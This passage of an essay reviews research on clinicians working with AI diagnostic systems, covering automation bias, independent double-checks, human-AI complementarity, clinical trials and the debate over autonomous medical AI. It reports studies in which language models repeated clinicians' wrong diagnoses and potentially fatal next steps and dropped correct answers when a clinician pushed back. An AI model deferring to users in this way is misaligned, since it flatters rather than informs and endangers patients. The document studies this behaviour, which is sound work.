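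Showing physicians several options, which might have left them more room to think, did no better than showing them a single recommendation. Physicians who saw options to consider were drawn to them whether they were good or bad, and those who saw options to avoid chose optimally in only 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that a single recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient because they did not have to work out why the model was offering contradictory plans.

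### When the clinician steers the system

So far the system has answered without access to the reviewer's opinion. But clinicians often type their opinion into a conversational model, and its error rate can then depend on the person who is supposed to check it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, gives the full results of their trial with a customised GPT-4. The researchers randomised 27 of the 70 physicians to see the model's opinion before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise their answers after reading the model's response. Each physician worked through up to six cases in an hour. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

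The physicians scored 75% on average with ordinary sources alone, 82% when the model gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The model alone scored 87%. Both ways of using the model were clearly better than ordinary sources alone. The three-point difference between them could easily be chance, because the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most directly, the physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

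In one consultation, a model's output described a patient as having a fever, and the physician pointed out that the case did not mention one. The model then withdrew the claim. The physician could catch the error because the case included the patient's temperature, 99.6 °F, which is below the usual fever threshold of 100.4 °F. Among physicians who answered before consulting the model, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the consultation and fell in 8%.

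The model also tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses, despite its instructions. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the model answered first, and 48% of the time when it answered after seeing them. Almost all participants said that the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, but some of that confidence must have come from the model restating their own opinions.

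A model that repeats a physician's opinion does no harm when the physician is right. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when the physician is wrong. They used 61 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 variants of eight models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each model first worked on a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

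When given an expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, no doubt partly because the list contained it. When given a list that left out the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. This effect ranged from a 29.8-point drop for GPT-4o to no measurable change for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading lists also contained potentially harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The companies have since released newer models, but a range this wide is a good reason for a hospital to test the model it uses.

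A model that resists wrong arguments also needs to accept good ones. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time, while the reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when the GPT-5 versions were wrong and the clinician was right, they changed their answer only about 27% of the time.

The clinician's rank also affects how often a model adopts their answer. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions together with a clinician's answer, and varied only the clinician's rank. When the answers differed, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer 3.5% of the time and to a specialist's 14.4% of the time. The model was slightly less accurate with a correct answer from a medical student than with no answer.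 When a wrong answer came with an invented but plausible explanation, models switched away from about 30% of their correct decisions.

The percentages come from exam questions, with no patient or real colleague, so they will not carry over to a ward. The pattern is still worrying for teams because nurses and juniors already say little in many cancer meetings, and a model that gives their views less weight would make it even harder for their correct objections to be heard.

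Lopez and colleagues found some partial remedies. When they added a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident, the three models they tried recovered the lost diagnoses and repeated fewer of the harmful steps, though GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones. Running the same case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% on average, while preserving 73% of the helpful steps.

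### Why another reviewer may add little

If one reviewer lets too many errors through, the obvious remedy is to add another. In the example, any reviewer can stop an error, so it survives only if all of them accept it. We multiply again, using for each added reviewer the chance that they accept an error that all the earlier reviewers accepted.

If reviewers are independent and each misses 20% of errors, this chance stays at 20%. Suppose instead that the first reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong outputs. The second sees that the system and a colleague agree, and accepts 80% of the remaining errors. The third sees three matching opinions and accepts 90% of the errors that the second missed.

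| Errors left in 1,000 scans (illustrative) | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who see earlier opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 100 |
| After one reviewer | 20 | 60 |
| After two | 4 | 48 |
| After three | about 1 | 43 |

Three people who can see that the others agree miss twice as many errors as one person working independently, although the hospital pays for three reviews in both cases.

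The 80% and 90% figures are invented, and the best real data on second readers show a smaller effect. Two people read every mammogram in the English breast screening programme, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records from 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, it made no difference whether the second reader knew.

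The five-point difference is modest and concerns false alarms more than missed cancers. When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, the programme called back slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Even this small difference may overstate the effect of hiding the decision, because screening centres differed in which arrangement they used. First readers had no earlier decision to see, yet they also called back fewer women where the second reader worked blind.

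Checks on medicines look worse. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of them, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Two signatures therefore show that both nurses were present, but not that the dose got the independent second check the hospital intended.

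### When advice makes errors less alike

The experiments with Chinese trainees suggest that giving several clinicians the same software does not necessarily lead them to make the same mistakes.

He and colleagues grouped the trainees' separate answers into imaginary committees of three and took the majority verdict on each scan. They then calculated how accurate each committee would have been if its members' errors had been independent. For example, three people who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78% of the time. The shortfall from this benchmark measures how much accuracy the committee loses because its members make mistakes on the same scans.

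| When trainees had the software's help | One trainee correct | Majority of three correct | Majority correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While classifying scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Committees without the software fell 5.1 points short of the benchmark. When the trainees used it while classifying the scans, the shortfall was 2.3 points, so the software made their errors less alike. When they had it only in the workshop, the shortfall grew to 6.4 points. In a second experiment, trainees used the software for 15 scans and then classified another 15 without it. Their errors on the second set were still less alike than those of trainees who had never had the software.

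A likely explanation is that beginners who have heard the same lecture misread the same scans in the same way. When software disagrees with them about a scan, each has a reason to look again, and their remaining mistakes overlap less. The workshop made mistakes overlap more, perhaps because it taught everyone the same approach before they had developed their own.

This result depends on the trainees rejecting most of the software's errors, because a majority vote makes the more common response even more common. The trainees accepted about a third of the errors. If three people each accept a third and decide independently, a majority of them will accept only about 26%. If each accepts 80%, a majority will accept about 90%, which is worse than any one of them alone.

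The committees also never met, so no trainee heard a confident colleague speak first or changed an answer to fit in. Overall accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. The trainees who had the software only while classifying scans recognised about 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for those who never had it.

### Recording judgements before combining them

These findings suggest recording each judgement before anyone combines them. The clinician looks at the case and saves a provisional answer, and the system gets the same case without the clinician's opinion. The answers become visible only after both are recorded, and if they differ, someone goes back to the scan or the blood test. A second clinician would also answer before seeing either answer.

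Everett and colleagues used a design close to this arrangement but did not test the arrangement itself. In one group the physician saw the model's answer before responding, and in the other the model was given the physician's answer first. Each order kept only one of the two opinions free of the other's influence, which may be part of why neither was clearly better overall.

Clinicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing a system's answer may not be more independent of it. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose 82 cases of difficult hormone disorders, then review the answers of a system called PULSE and revise their own. Three other junior specialists saw PULSE's answers together with the cases from the start. The first group's final diagnoses followed PULSE much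 more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, against 0.29 to 0.60 for the second group. Accuracy was similar in both groups.

The groups had five and three people, so differences between individuals could explain some of this. But a doctor who has struggled with a rare-disease case could plausibly give way to a well-argued alternative, even after writing down their own answer.

The written answer does provide a record. Huang and colleagues could calculate that each specialist in the first group corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes after seeing PULSE's answers, and could count the correct diagnoses that specialists abandoned after seeing them. They could not do this for the other group, which had no initial answers to compare. Similarly, a hospital whose radiologists see the software's marks before they read the scan cannot know how many opinions the software changed,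 or in which direction. The first answers should therefore stay on file after the clinician revises them.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the model went first and 688 seconds when they answered first. The difference was not statistically significant until the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which raised the second average to 723 seconds. An extra minute and a half is not much for one difficult patient, but it adds up to 46 minutes for 30 patients. There is no room for that in a cancer meeting that allows two or three minutes per patient, so the specialists would have to record their opinions beforehand.

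Hiding the first reader's decision from the second adds much less work where two people already examine every case. In the breast screening records, the readers disagreed about 3.57% of women when the first decision was hidden and 3.37% when it was visible, a difference of two disagreements to settle for every 1,000 women.

Staff under pressure will cut independent checks first. On the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses gave up on them partly because they had too few people and too little time, and partly because they found many of the checks pointless. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably right about that dose, and if a rule ignores her point, nurses will sign for checks they haven't done.

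A hospital could instead require separate judgements where a missed error would do the most harm, and for a random sample of everything else. The sample need not be large. If a system errs on 10% of scans, 200 scans will contain about 20 errors. A reviewer who judges independently, as in the first example, would miss about four of them, while one who relies on the system would miss about 12. To measure how much reviewers rely on the system in normal use, the hospital would have to let them work as usual on the sampled scans and have someone else read the same scans without seeing the system's output.

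## Whether clinicians and systems together decide better than either alone

A reviewer who catches some of a system's errors can still make its results worse, because reviewers also overrule correct answers. A hospital that counts only the errors that reviewers catch will not notice when this happens.

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, a program working alone diagnoses 90%, and the doctor using the program diagnoses 85%. The program makes the doctor more accurate, but it would make fewer mistakes on its own. Complementarity means that people and a system together perform better than either does alone. Here, that would require the doctor using the program to diagnose more than 90% of cases correctly.

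Charles Friedman proposed the "fundamental theorem" of medical computing in 2009. He claimed only that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it, and that claim has held up fairly well. People who write about the field often confuse it with the stronger claim that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) states the theorem in this stronger form and adds that recent results with language models contradict it.

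A clinic that must have a clinician make every decision can justify buying the software if clinicians decide better with it than without it. Complementarity, where the two together decide better than either alone, matters once the software could do the job without the clinician, because the clinic then needs to know what the clinician adds.

### What a review gains and loses

A clinician's review improves on the system alone only if it puts right more outputs than it spoils:

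P(system wrong) × correction rate > P(system right) × wrongful override rate

The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with right ones. The wrongful override rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Suppose the system gets 10% of cases wrong, and the reviewer has a correction rate of 40% and a wrongful override rate of 5%. Corrections add 4.0 percentage points to accuracy (10% × 40%), and wrongful overrides subtract 4.5 (90% × 5%). Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, even though the reviewer leaves 95% of the right outputs alone.

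A better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. If the reviewer goes on correcting 40% of errors, the review breaks even at these rates:

| Outputs the system gets right | Wrongful override rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% |

In the last row, the reviewer can afford to spoil about one right answer in 2,500.

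The Chinese trainees who classified lung nodules used software that was right about 25 of the 30 scans, or 83%. With its help, their scores rose to 75.5%, or 81.3% for those who had also practised with it, so they would have done better by copying its answers. They rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, but to get those scores they must also have rejected roughly a fifth of its right ones. The majority verdicts of three trainees from the group that had practised were right 88.8% of the time, better than both the software and three unaided trainees. This is complementarity, but it took three people, and the test had only 30 scans.

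The formula counts all errors equally, which can change the answer. If a program reads 1,000 scans for cancer, the 40 corrections might be missed cancers and the 45 wrongful overrides might be unnecessary repeat scans, an exchange most patients would gladly accept.

The formula also assumes that the clinician reviews every scan. Suppose the program marks 200 of the 1,000 scans as uncertain, and these contain 70 of its 100 errors. A clinician who reviews only those 200, with the same habits as before, corrects 28 errors and changes six or seven right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%. A clinician who would lower accuracy by reviewing every scan can therefore raise it by reviewing only the marked ones, provided that these include most of the program's errors.

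### Physicians and models on written cases

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. Combining them improved on the better partner's performance when people were better than the AI, and fell short of it when the AI was better. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision, as diagnosis does.

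A trial from the same year, Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, became the standard medical example. In it, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 alongside their ordinary sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Inexperience probably explains part of why physicians with GPT-4 did barely better than those without it, since many participants in such studies had never used an advanced model. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, a model customised for consultation clearly helped physicians, but they still scored slightly below the model alone.

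Working with a system can also make clinicians less accurate. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the model's predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without the model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

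By 2026 the models had improved. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series, which has since been replaced several times. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. In an earlier study, physicians had scored 34% with ordinary sources and 41% with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone had scored 42%. In a letter about the 2026 study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and physicians using ordinary sources cannot be clearly attributed to the model being better than physicians. Some caution is reasonable because the comparison used only five cases and took its physician scores from a different study.

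The researchers' emergency department test is stronger evidence. They gave o1 and two attending physicians the same text from the health records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital, at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists of possible diagnoses and mostly could not tell which came from a model. At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. At admission, when more information was available, o1 did so for 81.6% of patients, compared with 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

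Brodeur and colleagues compared a strong model, o1, with unaided physicians. They did not test what physicians would do with o1's answers, so the study is evidence about how hard it is for physicians and a model together to outperform either alone, not about whether any have done so. The model also read only text, most of it written by staff who had seen the patient. A triage nurse's note that a patient "looks grey and sweaty", for example, already includes some diagnostic judgment.

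The best evidence that physicians and models complement each other comes from combining answers they gave separately. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to combine more than 40,000 physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. Mixed groups of physicians and models beat single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. This is because physicians and models tend to fail on different cases, so when a model misses a diagnosis, at least one physician often gets it right.

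Combining physicians' opinions with the models' answers produced a real gain, but a formula did the weighting. No physician reviewed the models' answers, so none could overrule a right one or give in to a wrong one. The gain also depends on physicians and models continuing to make different errors. As physicians come to look things up in the same models, their opinions may add less, and a much stronger model would leave fewer errors for those opinions to offset.

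### Trials with patients

Image reading has the strongest record with real patients. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls better image interpretation AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and says randomised trials have validated it.

The largest trial of machine learning in breast screening, MASAI, led by Kristina Lång in Sweden, randomised more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores, with the software's marks to help. Screening found 29% more cancers in the software group, with 44% fewer readings. In the final results, from January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the software group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference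 could be due to chance, but the results count against the fear that fewer readings would increase the number of dangerous cancers missed.

The MASAI trial shows that radiologists with software do better than two radiologists without it. It cannot show that radiologists and software together do better than either alone, because a person read every mammogram and no group had the software alone. It does support having radiologists focus on the mammograms that the software rates as highest risk.

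Evidence on language models with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask, provide most of the care there. A program called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads what they type into the record and automatically shows green, yellow or red advice. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers work for Penda.

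In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had AI Consult. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

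The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. About 98% of patients in each group did well, which left little room for improvement. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, so detecting a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial also produced some of the only data on how clinicians treat a model's advice in ordinary work. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Those 232 rejections could have included at most 42 bad recommendations and 40 neutral ones, so at least 150 were rejections of good advice.

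That looks like a clear failure of the balance, but red alerts are an unrepresentative sample, since AI Consult issues them only when its output conflicts with what the officer has written. The officers also had the patient in the room, and might have known, for example, that a family could not pay for the recommended test. Still, the experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, and information they lacked is unlikely to explain most of those judgments.

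A trial can find no overall effect because two effects cancel out. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of a tool. Wang and Baiocchi split the overall effect into the sum of the effect of having the tool for the first time and the effect of having grown used to it. If an alarm raises accuracy by four points at first, but staff lose that gain as they learn to click it away, the trial will find no effect. A hospital would conclude that the alarm is useless, when the problem is that staff see too many alarms.

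A tool's "skilling" effect is how people perform when it is taken away after long use, compared with people who never had it. One proposed study design would measure this and related effects by giving some clinicians the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Few hospitals will want to go to this trouble, but without a similar study nobody can tell a bad tool from a good one whose output staff have stopped reading.

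### Building a system for the team it joins

If the team's joint result matters more than the model's own accuracy, developers could train the model to improve that result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tried this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) for a simple form of teamwork where a person either accepts a recommendation or works the case out alone.

They gave a right decision a value of 1, a wrong one a penalty of β, and the effort of working a case out a cost of λ. Accepting a recommendation that has probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p)β. A person who gets a proportion a of cases right can expect a − (1 − a)β − λ from doing the work. The person should therefore accept whenever p is at least

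a − λ / (1 + β)

With a penalty of 1 and an effort cost of 0.5, a person who is never wrong should rely on the model only when its confidence is at least 75%. Ordinary training also rewards the model for correct answers below that threshold, which the person will ignore. Bansal and colleagues instead trained the model to maximise the expected value of the joint decision, which favours being right and confident on the cases where the person will rely on it.

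This training method has a sensible aim but does not yet achieve it. On hospital records used to predict which patients would die, it slightly lowered a simple model's accuracy, from 88.1% to 87.7%, and raised the expected value of the joint decisions from 0.694 to 0.760. But when the researchers counted right and wrong decisions, the value fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The same mismatch appeared in most of their other data. Part of the expected gain came from greater confidence, which does not help a patient if the answer stays the same. The users were also simulated with equations that made them perfectly rational and, in these runs, never mistaken.

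Even with no people involved, a system built from the best parts can perform worse than one built from weaker parts. Bagci (2026), in *Beyond autonomy*, cites *The optimization paradox in clinical AI multi-agent systems* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that divided diagnosis among several AI agents. A system built from the best performer at each step interpreted test results with 85.5% accuracy but reached the right diagnosis for only 67.7% of patients. A system made of weaker parts that worked better together reached the right diagnosis for 77.4%.

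Bagci concludes that the connections between the parts matter more than the parts. One experiment cannot establish so general a rule, but it does show that the components' test scores cannot simply be added to get a score for the whole. A hospital that buys the best nodule detector and the best treatment model, and gives both to its best oncologist, still has to test the three together.

### The argument for leaving the physician out

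In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla drew a radical conclusion from this kind of evidence. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA, rests on three premises:

1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
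2. The gap will widen, because models are improving quickly while physicians lose skills by relying on them.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.

AI alone is likely to give better care at these tasks than physicians who use AI, and will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030. The title of Emanuel's later article, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, also limits the claim to some tasks. The claim does not cover surgery or childbirth.

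Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists many comparisons between AI systems and physicians. Physicians who graded 159 simulated consultations preferred Google's AMIE, a conversational system, to human doctors at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favourable ratings against 50%). OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors do in practice.

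Most of the patients in these studies were actors or written cases. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts, but doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, since they often do not know what matters. His evidence is an Oxford study in which laypeople using a model did much worse than the model did alone with written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), object that those laypeople were acting out somebody else's illness. One of them described "the worst headache of my life" as a bad headache, which a person who actually had the headache would be unlikely to do. The objection is fair, though real patients play down their symptoms too.

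Stronger evidence for Emanuel and Baker-Butler's position comes from a study of 461 real visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, then physicians saw the patients with those recommendations available. The physicians' own recommendations were worse than the system's. Because the system gathered its information from real patients, the study answers the objection about curated facts. However, the physicians may not have read the system's advice, and the study compared only recommendations, so it doesn't show which ones would have led to better recoveries.

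The evidence for the second premise is thinner. Models are improving quickly, and most of these studies tested models that are already old. The best evidence that doctors lose skill comes from an observational study of those who perform colonoscopies. Emanuel also says that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power cut takes their computers down. If so, hospitals have a reason to keep doctors practised at working without AI, whatever the models can do, and they could partly prevent the decline described in the premise.

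The argument depends most on its third premise. In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), an interview, Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. The arithmetic supports this for any reviewer with ordinary habits. Besides the pooled 106 experiments, the JAMA article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. It also cites the history of chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of computers and people.

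The pooled average doesn't establish a rule for all teams, because the experiments mostly tested the arrangements researchers happened to try, in which a person sees the system's answer and then decides. Zöller and colleagues got a different result by combining answers that people and models had given separately. Having a clinician review only the doubtful cases is another arrangement. Medicine also differs from chess, where both players can see the whole board, because a doctor may have information the system lacks. For example, she may know that the patient stopped taking her tablets last month, and an override based on that is much more likely to be right than one based on a hunch.

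According to the JAMA paper, teamwork fails largely because of algorithm aversion, which makes doctors more likely to override the system when it is right. The experiments on automation bias show the opposite problem, in which doctors correct fewer of the system's errors. Since telling doctors to trust the system more, or less, cannot fix both problems, a hospital would have to teach them when to overrule it. There is little evidence that anyone knows how to teach that.

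### Interests and replies

Two of the four JAMA authors stand to gain if they are right. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. Prasad, who finds the argument plausible, points out that JAMA regularly publishes essays by people who profit from what they recommend. That doesn't excuse JAMA, but it is a fair point about the argument, which has to be judged on the studies it cites. The authors' financial interests are a reason to check how they chose those studies.

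The American Medical Association also has an interest, because it represents people whose work is at stake. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people's reluctance is not evidence about who would treat them better. Whyte's more useful objection is that some of the studies cited are only simulations and some contradict the paper's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired. Emanuel agrees that few studies have taken place in real clinics, and attributes this to a lack of rules about liability and payment.

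In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji writes that decades of attempts to improve hospitals have shown that doing better on measurable steps does not always mean better care. His example is the Kenyan trial, where records improved but treatment failures did not fall. Most of the cited studies measure steps such as choosing a test or following a guideline.

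The lesson is sound, but the example could support either side. Every patient in that trial saw a clinical officer, and the officers rejected a good deal of sound advice, so Emanuel could cite it as a case of clinicians making the system less effective. Neither side has a trial that randomises patients to a physician, a physician with AI, or AI alone, and measures how many get better. One small randomised trial comes close for the narrow task of adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes. When a voice-based AI adjusted their insulin, patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

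Bagci argued for AI "teammates" in April, before the JAMA article appeared, so this is a rival view rather than a reply. Bagci argues that people contribute empathy, judgement in unprecedented cases and accountability, while AI contributes recall and steady attention to routine work. The successes Bagci cites are mostly programs that write up consultations or prepare cases for tumour boards. These show that AI can save doctors time, but not that doctors improve the AI's diagnoses. Bagci also cites research in which skilled clinicians gave up correct diagnoses because the software disagreed, which is evidence against pairing clinicians with AI at least as much as against letting AI work autonomously.

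Bagci and the JAMA authors disagree less than their titles suggest. Bagci accepts autonomy for simple, high-volume work, such as a program that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but rejects it for complicated, high-stakes decisions. The JAMA authors expect autonomy to arrive task by task. They differ on how far it will extend into those complicated decisions.

### What systems do and what they should do

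Hatherley claims that medical software works as part of shared decisions. This describes how hospitals use the software now, and none of these studies contradicts it. AI Consult was part of a shared decision in Nairobi whether or not it improved patients' outcomes.

The evidence matters for the separate claim that software *should* work only inside shared decisions. If clinicians are kept in the decision because they make it safer, that reason no longer holds wherever they wrongly override the system more often than they correct it. The reviewer in the first example catches 40% of the system's errors, which seems to be the kind of restraint Hatherley has in mind, but patients are slightly worse off with the review than without it.

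UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, believe clinicians must remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the result. Rodman is also an author of the study in which o1 outperformed two attending physicians on emergency department cases, so the view does not come from underrating the models. But if the accountable clinician also changes correct answers to wrong ones, this arrangement causes extra errors, and anyone who supports it should be willing to say how many they would accept.

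Wachter adds that physicians do more in a consultation than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value this. Prasad, an oncologist, replies that someone other than an oncologist can provide the comfort. Some patients might be better served by a kind local nurse who visits them at home, with AI doing the technical reasoning, than by a trip to a specialist's clinic. This would still be a human-machine team, but its human member would be a nurse whose job is to comfort the patient.

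The answer can therefore differ between two decisions about the same patient. A biopsy can settle whether the woman with the cough has a malignant nodule, so a hospital could count how often its radiologists improve on the software's diagnoses and how often they make them worse. There is no such right answer about whether she should have the treatment that keeps her away from her husband for weeks, so the hospital cannot judge that decision by the same count. Better scores on diagnosis would not show that either the program or her surgeon should make that choice for her.

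## Where decision support ends and independent decision-making begins

A program's accuracy is separate from its execution authority, the power to carry out a clinical action without a person approving that particular case. OpenAI's o1 named the right diagnosis at triage more often than two attending physicians did, but it had no execution authority and could not order even a blood test. An implanted defibrillator follows fairly simple rules about heart rhythm, but it has execution authority because it shocks the patient's heart without waiting for approval.

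Hatherley assumes that a clinician shares in every decision, so for that argument, a system is an independent decision-maker if it has execution authority, meaning it can act without a clinician. Accuracy and sophistication are the wrong tests, because doctors can ignore an accurate program and a crude one can act alone. A hospital can check for execution authority by asking whether prescriptions would still reach the pharmacy if every clinician stopped work for an hour. If they would, the software that sends them has it.

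### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in November, presents a scale that sorts systems by execution authority. The table uses the paper's levels and adds examples of where some systems would fall.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Show information | A program that finds the current treatment guideline for a team meeting |
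| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend something for this patient | The oesophageal cancer tool |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that goes ahead once a person approves it | Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah, while a physician approves each one |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits, with nobody approving the case | ChestLink's reports on normal chest X-rays |
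| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt what it does | A hypothetical program that runs a patient's diabetes care for months, changing drugs as it goes |

Suppose a program recommends another scan in three months for the woman with the cough. At A1, a doctor who agrees has to write the order. At A2, the program has already filled in the order and the doctor only has to press a button, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

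At A3 the program books the scan, and the first person to think about the booking may be the woman herself when the letter arrives. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, removing the independent radiologist would let all 100 errors through instead of 20. (The radiologist's wrongful overrides disappear as well, so care does not necessarily get worse.)

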